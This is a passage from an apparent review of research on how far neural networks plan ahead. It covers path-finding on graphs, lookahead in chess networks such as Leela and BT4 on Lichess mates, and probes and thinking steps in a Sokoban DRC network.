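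The network had learned to count neighbours, a shortcut that can work well because two nodes with many neighbours in a random graph are usually connected. Ye and colleagues prove for their simplified transformer that graphs beyond its capacity push training towards this rule, since it is the only way to get those answers right. Graphs within its capacity push training towards joining paths. When Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with distances above nine, the ordinary transformer also solved the chains.

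Adding deeper puzzles to the training set could therefore shorten a network's horizon instead of extending it. Ye and colleagues found that networks also generalized poorly when they had trained only on graphs well within their capacity, so the best training set included graphs right at the limit of that capacity.

### Graphs memorized in the weights

All these methods start from a graph in the prompt. A network can also memorize a graph during training, and then it may not need to follow any edges.

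In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on a single large path-star graph with fixed labels. The networks saw every edge in both directions, as separate pairs of neighbouring nodes. For 75 percent of the paths, they also learned to name the first node when given the node at the far end. The test used the remaining paths, which the networks had seen only as separate edges.

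The networks did far better than guessing and in some cases were 100 percent accurate. The paths had six to ten edges, in graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. This is surprising because training on the first node alone fails on much smaller graphs when they appear in the prompt.

The researchers explain the result by contrasting two ways to store a graph. In associative memory, the network stores the edges in a lookup table, and finding the first node of a ten-edge path takes a long series of lookups. That procedure should be very hard to learn from the final answer alone. In geometric memory, the network stores each node as a vector, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, and nodes on the same path end up close together. The network can then compare the far end of a path with each possible first node and choose the closest one.

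In a simplified example, each node has a vector of two numbers. Suppose the node at the far end of a path has (0.9, 0.2), and the two possible first nodes have (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0.92 for the first candidate and 0.29 for the second, so the network picks the first. The calculation is the same whether the path has two edges or ten.

Two findings support this account. The vectors for the first and last nodes of a path were more similar to each other than to those of other paths, even in networks trained only on single edges. The networks also failed to learn the task when the researchers froze the vectors at random values so that this arrangement could not form.

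Nobody knows why deep networks arrange their memory this way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several obvious explanations and rejected them. The arrangement forms even without training on whole paths, and even in networks with enough capacity for a lookup table. A lookup table isn't harder to learn, since on small graphs it formed in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. For path-star graphs, a lookup table also doesn't take much more storage than the geometric arrangement.

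Geometric memory is a shortcut in a puzzle test because the network connected distant nodes during training and can now answer without examining the steps between them. Fresh random labels for every puzzle rule out this shortcut, which remains possible when a test reuses one map or one set of facts. So far, the evidence for such shortcuts comes from artificial graphs, and results on similar reasoning in natural language are mixed.

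### What a layer count says about a horizon

The number of layers doesn't give a useful upper limit on the planning horizon of a large language model. Even if each layer only doubled the network's reach, a few dozen layers would cover more steps than any puzzle in these tests requires. The number of layers doesn't give a lower limit either, because training may never produce a method that uses the layers well.

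Changing the number of layers is more informative. If one extra layer doubles the depth that a network can solve, as in the lookup task, the number of layers was probably the limiting factor. If extra layers change nothing, as with Xu and colleagues' small transformer, something else is limiting the network.

An exact limit can also expose shortcuts. A two-layer network of the type Ye and colleagues analyse cannot join paths between nodes more than nine edges apart. If it reliably answers correctly for such nodes, it is almost certainly using some other rule, such as counting neighbours.

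The theorems also suggest that small changes in architecture could have a large effect. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction runs the same two layers repeatedly, and each extra run doubles the size of the graph it can handle. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reuses some of its layers too. If training taught such a model to join paths, a few more repetitions could let it plan much further ahead without writing out any steps.

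These results are hardest to apply to chess and Sokoban. On a graph, every edge is in the prompt or in memory, so a network can start joining stretches of a path anywhere. In chess and Sokoban, the network has to work out what the board will look like after each move, and in chess the choice of move also depends on the opponent's replies. A formula such as 1 + 2^(k−3) therefore doesn't give the number of plies a 15-layer chess network looks ahead.

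## Mate-in-n and other chess puzzles

Chess networks that pick a move in a single forward pass solve most mates in five, which are nine plies long. These scores alone are weak evidence that the networks look nine plies ahead, because a network can find many of the answers by recognizing learned patterns. Experiments that alter a network's internal state give better evidence of lookahead, but over fewer plies. In Leela's policy network, this evidence is strong for the third ply, weaker for the fifth and faint for the seventh.

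### How Lichess makes its puzzles

Most chess tests of lookahead use puzzles from Lichess, which has published millions of them. Jenner and colleagues explain that a program creates these puzzles by using an engine to search human games for positions where only one move keeps a side's advantage. Each puzzle starts just after the opponent's last move and comes with a solution line of the solver's moves and the opponent's replies. The solver's later moves also rarely have an equally good alternative, which Razlighi and colleagues found in only 0.7 percent of the later positions.

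Lichess also rates each puzzle by how often people solve it. The 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used have ratings from 399 to 2867. A rating measures how hard people find a puzzle, which depends on more than its length. A short puzzle can have a high rating because its key move looks absurd, and a long one can have a low rating because every move is an obvious check.

Tags describe a puzzle's content, such as a sacrifice or the length of a mate. They apply to the whole solution, so they can mislead a researcher who scores only the first move. Of 1,001 test puzzles tagged as sacrifices, Razlighi and colleagues found only 699 in which the solver gives up material on the first move.

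### Why mates are unusual

Most mating attacks consist largely of checks. A player in check must move the king, block the check or capture the checking piece, and often has only one legal way to do so. A mate in four, which is seven plies long, can therefore contain very few lines of play. The final position is also easy to judge, since checkmate needs no estimate of who stands better.

Mating patterns recur from game to game. In a back-rank mate, for example, a rook or queen reaches the last row while the king is stuck behind its own pawns. A network trained on thousands of such positions may recognize the attack without working out the moves ahead.

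Razlighi and colleagues trained two models, and both did better on mates than on other puzzles. Both started as general-purpose generators, one for images and one for video, and learned chess from pictures of three million Lichess puzzles. The image model marks the next move on the board. The video model learned to draw up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies, but only its first move counts in the scores below.

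| How the puzzle ends | Video model, first move correct | Image model, first move correct | Number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 853 |
| Mate in 2 | 87.2% | 85.3% | 944 |
| Mate in 3 | 76.7% | 69.6% | 313 |
| Mate in 4 or more | 64.4% | 64.4% | 90 |
| Without a mate | 57.5% | 56.4% | 7,800 |

Accuracy falls as mates get longer, but it is still higher on the longest mates than on puzzles without a mate. A network's accuracy on mates is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a seven-ply line that wins a pawn. The group of longest mates has only 90 puzzles, so its accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

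### Leela's score on mates in one to five

The strongest published results on long mates are for BT4, a newer and larger Leela policy network than the one Jenner and colleagues examined. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4's accuracy without search, measured on 85,000 mates, falls from 99.6 percent on mates in one to 70.7 percent on mates in five.

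The BT4 paper doesn't state whether a puzzle counts as solved when the first move is right or only when the whole line is. In earlier studies of chess networks, Ruoss and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution, as did Monroe and Chalmers (2024) in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. The BT4 paper may do the same. It gives a combined accuracy of 93.2 percent, but the average over all the puzzles in its five sets would be about 89.6 percent, so the combined figure may come from a different set of puzzles.

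The scores would mean very different things under different rules. If the scores count whole lines, a network that solves a mate in five must find the first move and then solve the remaining mate in four. Dividing the score for mates in five by the score for mates in four gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds that first move. The last column gives this estimate for each length.

| Puzzle | Plies | Reported accuracy | Estimated first-move accuracy, if the score counts whole lines |
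|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 91.1% |

The estimate assumes that the mate in four left over from a longer puzzle is as hard for the network as an ordinary mate in four, which may not be true. But it shows how much the scoring rule affects the conclusion. BT4's first-move accuracy clearly falls with each move added to the mate if the scores are for first moves, but may hardly fall after mates in three if they are for whole lines.

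BT4 even fails a few mates in one, and a short horizon cannot explain those failures. In one position, White can mate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 percent. When the researchers removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 percent.

Their analysis of the network's internal state suggests why. BT4 had encoded the information needed for the mate, namely that a bishop supports the queen on h7 and that the black rook does not defend that square. But the pawn on g2 made White's position look secure, which shifted the network towards a more cautious move.

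### Earlier scores on mixed puzzles

A 2024 study by Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network could solve difficult chess puzzles without search. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned from about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization could not explain this result, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training. The policy network of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that inspired Leela, solved 56.1 percent without search.

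These figures combine puzzles of all lengths, so they don't show how accuracy changes with depth. They also depend on how a program turns a network's output into a move. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network that solved 93.5 percent of the same puzzles when it chose moves directly. When their program instead looked explicitly one ply ahead, using the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and picking the best, it solved 97.6 percent, with fewer than half as many failures.

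### How whole-line scoring creates a slope

If a network finds the right move 60 percent of the time in every position, and its successes are independent, it will solve 60 percent of one-move puzzles, 36 percent of two-move, 22 percent of three-move and 13 percent of four-move puzzles. Its solve rate falls steeply with depth even though depth does not affect its accuracy on any single move.

Razlighi and colleagues measured this effect by scoring the same answers both ways. For whole-puzzle scores, they gave the models the true board after each of the opponent's replies and required every move to be right, as Lichess does.

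| Solver's moves in the puzzle | Image model, whole puzzle | Video model, whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| 4 or more | 11.4% | 12.3% |

The video model's whole-puzzle score falls from 25.8 percent on three-move puzzles to 12.3 percent on puzzles of four or more moves, while its first-move accuracy barely changes, from 57.4 to 57.1 percent. This part of the decline therefore comes from the larger number of chances to make a mistake, and gives no evidence that the first move of a longer puzzle is harder for the model.

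First-move accuracy is lower on three-move puzzles than on one-move puzzles, where it equals the whole-puzzle score of 92.2 percent. But many one-move puzzles are mates in one, so the drop may partly reflect a change in the kind of puzzle.

Mistakes within a puzzle are not independent, because some puzzles are hard throughout. The image model solved 38.3 percent of whole puzzles, but it would have solved 33.1 percent if it had made mistakes independently at the same rate. Dividing a whole-line score by the number of moves, or taking a root of it, therefore gives only a rough estimate of first-move accuracy, which a lookahead test should report directly.

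Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers read a model's answer. The image model turns random noise into a picture in 20 steps. Its first-move accuracy was 56.0 percent when Razlighi and colleagues let it finish, and 62.5 percent when they read the strongest marks after one step. The early picture blends all the moves that are likely under the model, whereas the finished picture shows one move drawn at random from them. All the first-move and whole-puzzle percentages in the tables for these two models use the one-step reading.

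### Accuracy by engine depth

Mate length applies only to mates, so Razlighi and colleagues also grouped their puzzles by the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish picks the answer. They compared the models with three simpler methods:

- The one-ply rule, described earlier, prefers a mate, then a capture, then a check.
- A copying rule takes the 16 training positions that look most like the puzzle and plays their most common answer.
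- A random player picks any legal move.

| Engine depth | Video model | Image model | One-ply rule | Copying rule | Random move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 29.2% | 5.6% |
| 2–3 | 47.5% | 48.0% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 4.9% |
| 4–5 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 23.6% | 20.3% | 4.8% |
| 6–9 | 41.0% | 37.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| 10–30 | 44.8% | 39.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% | 5.1% |

Both models get much worse once the answer is no longer Stockfish's immediate choice, but beyond that point their accuracy barely changes with depth. The video model's apparent recovery at depths 10–30 is probably noise, since that group has only 145 puzzles and a margin of error of about eight points.

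The one-ply rule is a better baseline than a random move. It solves almost a quarter of the deepest puzzles because the right move is often a capture or a check, even though searching one ply is not enough to show why that move is right. A network that had learned only to prefer captures and checks would score about five times as well as a random player at depths 10–30. The video model's lead over the rule shrinks only from 27 points at depth 1 to 21 points at the greatest depths.

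If the video model found its answers purely by looking ahead a fixed distance, its accuracy should drop to the level of the simple rules on puzzles that require looking further. Its accuracy stays above that level even at depths of 10 and more. The engine labels may overstate how far a solver must look, or the model may recognize which moves tend to work in certain kinds of position. This curve is therefore weak evidence that the model looks 30 plies ahead.

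Puzzle difficulty explains much of the drop in accuracy on deeper puzzles, which are also harder for people. The video model finds the first move in 42.2 percent of puzzles with an engine depth of 6 or more and in about 65 percent of the others, a gap of roughly 23 points. When Razlighi and colleagues compared puzzles with similar ratings, the gap shrank to 2.4 points. For the image model, it shrank from about 25 points to 8.3.

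Controlling for a puzzle's rating may also remove some of the effect of depth. People may fail a puzzle because it requires a long calculation, in which case its high rating partly measures depth. The comparison shows that engine depth adds little once we know how hard people find a puzzle, but it doesn't show that depth makes no difference to the model.

### What happens when one piece changes

A model that recalls a familiar position might keep playing the remembered move after a small change has made it bad. To test this, Razlighi and colleagues removed one piece from each puzzle or moved it to a neighbouring square, without changing the squares of the original answer. They then used Stockfish to sort the new boards into those where the original move was still clearly best and those where a different move was clearly best.

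| Method | Keeps its move when that move is still best | Keeps its move when another is best | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model | 95.8% | 37.0% | 45.5% |
| Image model | 94.7% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| Copying the nearest position | 36.2% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Copying rule, 16 positions | 56.5% | 48.1% | 12.5% |

The models usually respond when a change to the position matters, while the copying methods barely react. In one puzzle, the image model correctly sacrifices a rook on h6 to force mate in three. Adding a white bishop on c3 guards h8, so the queen can mate there at once, and the model switches to the queen move. Removing either that bishop or the black pawn that blocks the king's escape lowers the model's confidence in the queen move.

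The models also do well on puzzles unlike those in their training data. When a puzzle differed from the nearest training position on 13 to 16 of the 64 squares, copying that position's answer worked 8.7 percent of the time, while the image model solved 50.4 percent of these puzzles even with its less accurate 20-step reading.

Flexible pattern recognition could still explain these results. A model applying a rule such as "mate with the queen if a piece guards her square and the king cannot escape" would respond correctly to the extra bishop using only the current board. The models also chose the old move on more than a third of the boards where another move had become best, so they do not respond reliably to changes.

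### Connect Four, where the depth is exact

Chess engines cannot give an exact required depth for most puzzles, but a program can solve Connect Four completely. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. Razlighi and colleagues used 1,000 hard positions in which neither side has an immediate win or an immediate threat. In 936 of these, the player to move can force a win, and a move counts as correct if it preserves that win.

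| Player's own moves needed to win | Image model keeps the win |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 81.5% |
| 4–7 | 84.9% |
| 8–11 | 79.5% |
| 12 or more | 72.5% |

In every group, the model scored 14 to 21 points higher than a simple rule-based player that wins at once if it can, blocks the opponent's immediate wins, and otherwise plays near the centre. A win in 12 of the player's own moves is 23 plies long, so the curve seems at first to show that the model plans very far ahead.

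Several columns often keep the win, and a sense of which positions are good may be enough to find one. A model that is accurate on single moves also may not be able to carry out the win. The related video model kept the win on 72.0 percent of the hard positions with the one-step reading and 64.5 percent with full sampling. Against a perfect opponent, it won only 28.7 percent of the games it started from a winning position, even though it made a fresh prediction on every move.

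### How interventions reveal lookahead inside Leela

Because scores leave so many explanations open, Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's policy network. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that were at least three plies long and applied three filters:

1. They removed every puzzle in which a much weaker version of Leela gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent.
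2. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50 percent.
3. They kept only puzzles in which the weak version gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that there was one main line to look for.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent of the original set. Lookahead is easier to detect in these puzzles because shallow heuristics are likely to fail and the network's main line is known. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

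Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. To find out which squares matter, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the best move without affecting the weak network much. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it again on the original board with its numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the best move lost much of its probability, that square had carried important information.

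In the knight sacrifice described earlier, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece moves there until the third ply. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands on the first move.

The same thing happened across the whole set. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers also took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first ply's target. It averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

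They also found an attention head in layer 12 that seems to carry this information back to the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and the researchers cut only this head's link from the third ply's target square to the first ply's target square. This changed one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent.

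Other heads follow the moves of a particular kind of piece. In puzzles longer than three plies, the researchers blocked the links through which the piece moved on the third ply could affect other squares from its new position. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. Leela appears to use information about what a piece could do after it has moved.

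### How much the probe adds

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal state. Given the first move, it predicted the target square of the third ply with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random weights.

The comparison with a random network shows that the probe's accuracy does not come entirely from the probe itself, but the comparison is weak. In these forcing puzzles, the board and the first move might often be enough to guess the third ply. A trained network could therefore make the third ply easier for a probe to predict just by representing the current board well.

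Razlighi and colleagues used a stricter comparison on their image model. They gave a second probe a detailed description of the board and the true first move. This probe scored 41.4 for the solver's next move, on a scale where a perfect ranking of the squares scores 100, while a probe that read the image model's internal state scored 47.1. For the opponent's reply, the scores were 40.9 and 47.8. The model holds extra information about future moves, but much of what a probe can read from it is also available from the board and the first move. These scores are not comparable with the 92 percent for Leela, since the measure and the puzzles differ.

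The evidence for lookahead in Leela comes mainly from the interventions, which show that the network uses the information. Interventions are needed because a model can draw a whole line of play, as the video model does, even when its first move depends little on the opponent's reply in that line. When Razlighi and colleagues replaced the reply in the video with either a strong refutation or a weak move, the choice of first move differed between the two in only 0.8 percent of 1,000 puzzles.

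The replies it draws are also biased. It drew the opponent's best reply 51.4 percent of the time after a correct first move and 28.6 percent of the time after a wrong one, when the reply often made the mistake look as if it worked. A readable plan therefore doesn't prove that a model used that plan to decide.

Training on continuations improved the video model's first move. With one million puzzles, accuracy rose from 33.7 to 41.7 percent. The gain was 14.7 points on puzzles with one solver move and 6.3 points on those with four or more. This suggests that the main benefit was not a longer planning horizon, which we would expect to help most on long puzzles.

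### The fifth and seventh plies

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines in the same version of Leela. Altering the target square of the fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most kinds of five-ply puzzle. The effect depended strongly on where the pieces landed. It was largest when the opponent recaptured on the square the solver had just moved to and the solver then moved to a new square.

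The effects were small for the seventh ply, which is the solver's fourth move. A probe identified that move's target square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network did. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is close to the limit of Leela's lookahead.

Cruz also used looser criteria to select puzzles for this part of the study, because long puzzles are scarce. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20 percent, and it no longer had to find the opponent's reply. This left about 2,200 puzzles. Some may be easier to solve by heuristics, and others may have several plausible replies, which would make any single seventh ply harder to detect. The faint signal could therefore be due to limits of the method as well as limits of the network.

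Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play, using 609 puzzles in which the network favored two first moves, each leading to a different third ply. Interfering with the third-ply square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that Leela represents both lines and that each affects the choice between them. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each arrangement of squares, and in many cases the two first moves did not start out equally likely.

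If these measurements also apply to BT4, something other than a complete nine-ply calculation must explain its score on mates in five. BT4 is a stronger network and might look further ahead, but nobody has measured the effects of distant plies in it on a comparable scale. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* finds the same three-ply lookahead in the knight sacrifice. While BT4 evaluates the knight move to g6, features related to a rook attack are active on h4, and information from them reaches g6.

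### What pattern recognition could still explain

A network might learn the knight sacrifice as one large pattern, which could include a knight that can reach g6, a pawn that must capture it, a trapped king and a rook that can reach h4. To check whether a position fits, the network would need information about h4. Altering h4 would then change the network's answer, and a probe could read the rook's move from that square, even if the network never worked out the board after each ply.

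Such a network would still use information about a future move, so it would meet a broad definition of lookahead. But its planning horizon would apply only to patterns it had learned. Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Some of the evidence favours a more general method. The attention head in layer 12 responds to the same relation between squares whether it occurs on plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. If the network had stored each combination separately, it is not obvious why they would share one component.

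Other findings suggest specialized patterns. Many of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept after filtering involve sacrifices. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The signs of lookahead were generally much weaker in the other 17 percent, where cutting the head's link from the third ply to the first had less effect than cutting all its other links. Cruz also found that this head plays a larger part in lines that end in mate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't.

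Unfamiliar positions would help separate the two explanations, because a general method should still work where stored patterns do not apply. Cruz wanted puzzles in which two first moves each sacrifice a piece and force mate in two, but found none among Lichess's four million puzzles and made some by hand. Although these mates are only three plies long and fairly simple, Leela didn't always choose one. In one position it chose a rook move over both mates, and it switched to a mate only after a change to the board made the rook moves less attractive.

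## Sokoban levels and extra thinking time

The most closely studied Sokoban network solves more levels when it gets a few time steps to compute before it moves, which is good evidence that it plans. How far ahead it plans is harder to say, because researchers can read box moves from its internal state 50 steps before they happen, yet the network fails on every level of a simple zig-zag pattern once the board is 16 squares wide.

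### Why early pushes depend on later ones

To push a box, the player must stand on the side opposite the direction of travel. A box against a straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall. If that stretch of wall has no free target, the level is lost, though the player may keep moving for a long time. Even a box on a target can make a level unsolvable if it blocks the way for another box.

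Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which their network made such a mistake. It first pushed box C one square to the right, then cut off box B when it tried to bring box A to its target. A solver can see that the first push is a mistake only by following the routes of the other boxes. After six thinking steps, the network placed A first and left room for B and C.

The training rewards also encourage hasty moves. The network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. Placing the nearest box brings an early reward even when it makes the level unsolvable.

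### A network that carries its plan forward

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer's memory consists of 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates each square by combining information from the 3×3 patch around it, an operation called a convolution. A separate connection spreads the average and maximum of each channel across the whole board.

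The best-known version is DRC(3,3), which applies its three layers three times per move and carries its memory over to the next move. Each thinking step therefore adds nine layer updates, so six steps add 54.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, which has only 1.29 million parameters. It learned by trial and error from 900,000 levels, without a search program or a supplied model of the game. It solved 99.3 percent of new levels from the easiest standard set and 76.6 percent of those from the middle set.

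### Difficulty sets built from earlier failures

The standard levels come from a collection called Boxoban, which Guez and colleagues released. Each has four boxes on a 10×10 board whose outer squares are all wall. The collection has three difficulty sets:

- **Unfiltered.** These levels come straight from a level generator.
- **Medium.** Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a small DRC failed in ten attempts. It had one layer, applied once per move, and they erased its memory before every move. It solved about 95 percent of the easy levels.
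- **Hard.** From a separate medium collection, they kept 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) failed in ten attempts. That network had trained on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85 percent.

None of these rules measures how many steps ahead a solver must look. A level may be in the hard set because it needs a long plan, because its boxes are crowded, or because its layout is unusual. The hard label is also partly circular, because an earlier DRC's failures define the set. This is one reason a new DRC might do badly on it.

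The sets do capture some difficulty that is not specific to DRCs. Taufeeque and colleagues compared DRCs with ResNets, which are image-processing networks without memory. ResNets and DRCs that did equally well on the easier levels also did about equally well on the harder ones.

The filter for the medium set may also inflate the benefit of thinking time. It removed levels that a network could solve with one update and no memory, so extra computation is probably unusually useful on the levels that remain. Most thinking-time results come from this set.

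### What six thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues first tried thinking steps by making their trained networks stay in place at the start of a level. With up to ten such steps, DRCs solved about 5 percent more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. This is the difference between a larger gain and a smaller loss:

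| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, now in fewer steps | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, in the same number of steps | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, now in more steps | 5.3% |
| Solved neither time | 16.5% |

Thinking time therefore shortened a solution more often than it rescued a level. Beyond 16 thinking steps, the success rate fell slightly.

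Levels that the network needed more thinking steps to solve had longer optimal solutions on average. A smaller network, DRC(1,1), also solved more levels when given thinking time, but the additional levels did not have longer solutions. Extra time seems to have helped the larger network find longer solutions, but only to have made the smaller one more reliable at finding solutions of about the same length.

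The network also became less greedy. In the levels that it failed without thinking time but solved with six thinking steps, it had originally put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and thinking time delayed this placement. DRC(1,1) similarly placed its first three boxes later and its last one sooner. This is good evidence of lookahead, because the network changed its early pushes in a way that helped with later ones.

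The number of thinking steps the network needed was at best weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a conventional search program, expanded when Taufeeque and colleagues used it to solve the levels. A* always expands the position with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. They estimated the remaining steps by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target.

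The network's method therefore probably differs from A*, but the result does not rule out every kind of search, because a search program with a better estimate would expand different positions. Thinking time is related to solution length but hardly to search effort, so the network may use it more for tracing long routes than for trying many alternatives.

### Reading the plan

To see what changes during thinking time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict future box moves from the network's memory. For each square, the probe predicts the direction a box will next move off it, or that no box will. They trained and tested it on hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each attempt, when the plan is still forming. The probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

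The researchers then edited the memory at a box's current square so that the probe read a different direction. The box moved in the new direction in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the rate rose to 82.5 percent. Similar edits to the player's own route succeeded in only 20.7 percent of cases by the same measure, so the plan that determines the network's moves consists mainly of box pushes.

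In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed the whole route along which their own DRC(3,3) network pushed a box. They made 200 levels in which one box could reach a target by a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. They then edited its memory to mark the short route as unused and to mark the first push of the long route. When they made these edits in the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random edits of similar size.

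Bush and colleagues also found that the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and that the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The probes became more accurate over five thinking steps. This readable plan emerged early in training, at about the time the network began to solve more levels with extra thinking time.

The edits show that the network uses the pushes marked in its memory, but they do not show that a push planned for 50 steps later affects the current one. The readable plan is 50 steps long, and the part that influences the next move may be shorter.

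A probe can also read a long plan from a network without memory. A similar probe applied to a ResNet, which computes everything afresh at each step, predicted about 80 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

### Walking in circles

The network also gets thinking time that experimenters don't add: on some levels it walks the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. Each step lowers the score, but a short loop can be worthwhile if it prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

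Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 percent of the early loops. When the researchers instead replaced each loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60 percent of levels.

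The plan was also worse than usual when a loop began. The researchers scored the probe's predictions on hard levels with F1, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and is 100 percent when there are neither. F1 was 51 percent at the start of a loop and 68 percent at matching times in other attempts. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points in the other attempts. The faster rise is weak evidence by itself, since a poor plan has more room to improve.

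The most convincing evidence comes from retraining. The researchers added an action that let the player stand still, and in some training runs they penalized it less than walking. As the penalty for standing still got smaller, the player stood still more and walked in loops less, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Some loops remained even when the penalty was small, so a few are probably accidents.

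Even without forced thinking steps, the network can still get several steps' worth of computation by pacing around, so the gain of 4.7 points understates how much it depends on extra computation. Pacing also makes the number of steps the network takes to solve a level a poor measure of the level's length.

### The zig-zag test

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on boards larger than any in its training. The final part of the network accepts only 10×10 boards, so they replaced it with a simple readout that works at any size. On medium levels, the readout matched the original network's move 77.9 percent of the time.

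With this change, the network solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were more than ten squares in both width and height. On most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more did not. However, one level needed 32 thinking steps, another needed 128, and a third was solvable with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more.

The simpler zig-zag test has boxes on the left of an n×n board and targets on the right. Walls between them form vertical lanes, so the route runs up one lane and down the next. The researchers can make the level as large as they like by adding and lengthening lanes. The network solved every level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and none from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, the player pushed boxes through some lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

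In this result, n is the width of the board, not the required depth, so a success curve would misleadingly suggest a sharp planning horizon. As n grows, the route gets longer but the choices along it stay simple, as in a long maze corridor.

### Why the plan stops growing

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain the failure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network. They found that many of the network's channels each represent one direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

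Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 6. The box must move right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the network's method, the "box right" channel first becomes active at the two ends of this route, squares 1 and 5. One convolution extends the plan by one square from each end, to squares 2 and 4. The next convolution completes the plan by adding square 3.

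Other connections let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the plan tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along the route and weaken it so that another route can replace it. Where two directions are represented at the same square, the stronger number suppresses the weaker.

This method favours short routes only because they usually connect first. The researchers showed this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It completed both and kept the longer one.

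Thinking steps give the plan more time to grow, but they don't solve the larger zig-zag levels because the numbers representing the plan also fade as it spreads. On a 40×40 board, the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, so its connections had never needed to carry a plan further.

A simple calculation shows why waiting does not help. If each new square received 80 percent of the strength of the one before, the plan would fall to about 4 percent of its original strength after 15 squares. More thinking steps would not change this ratio. If the connections were 20 percent stronger, each square would receive 96 percent, and 54 percent of the strength would remain after 15 squares. (These percentages are only an illustration, and the real network is less regular.)

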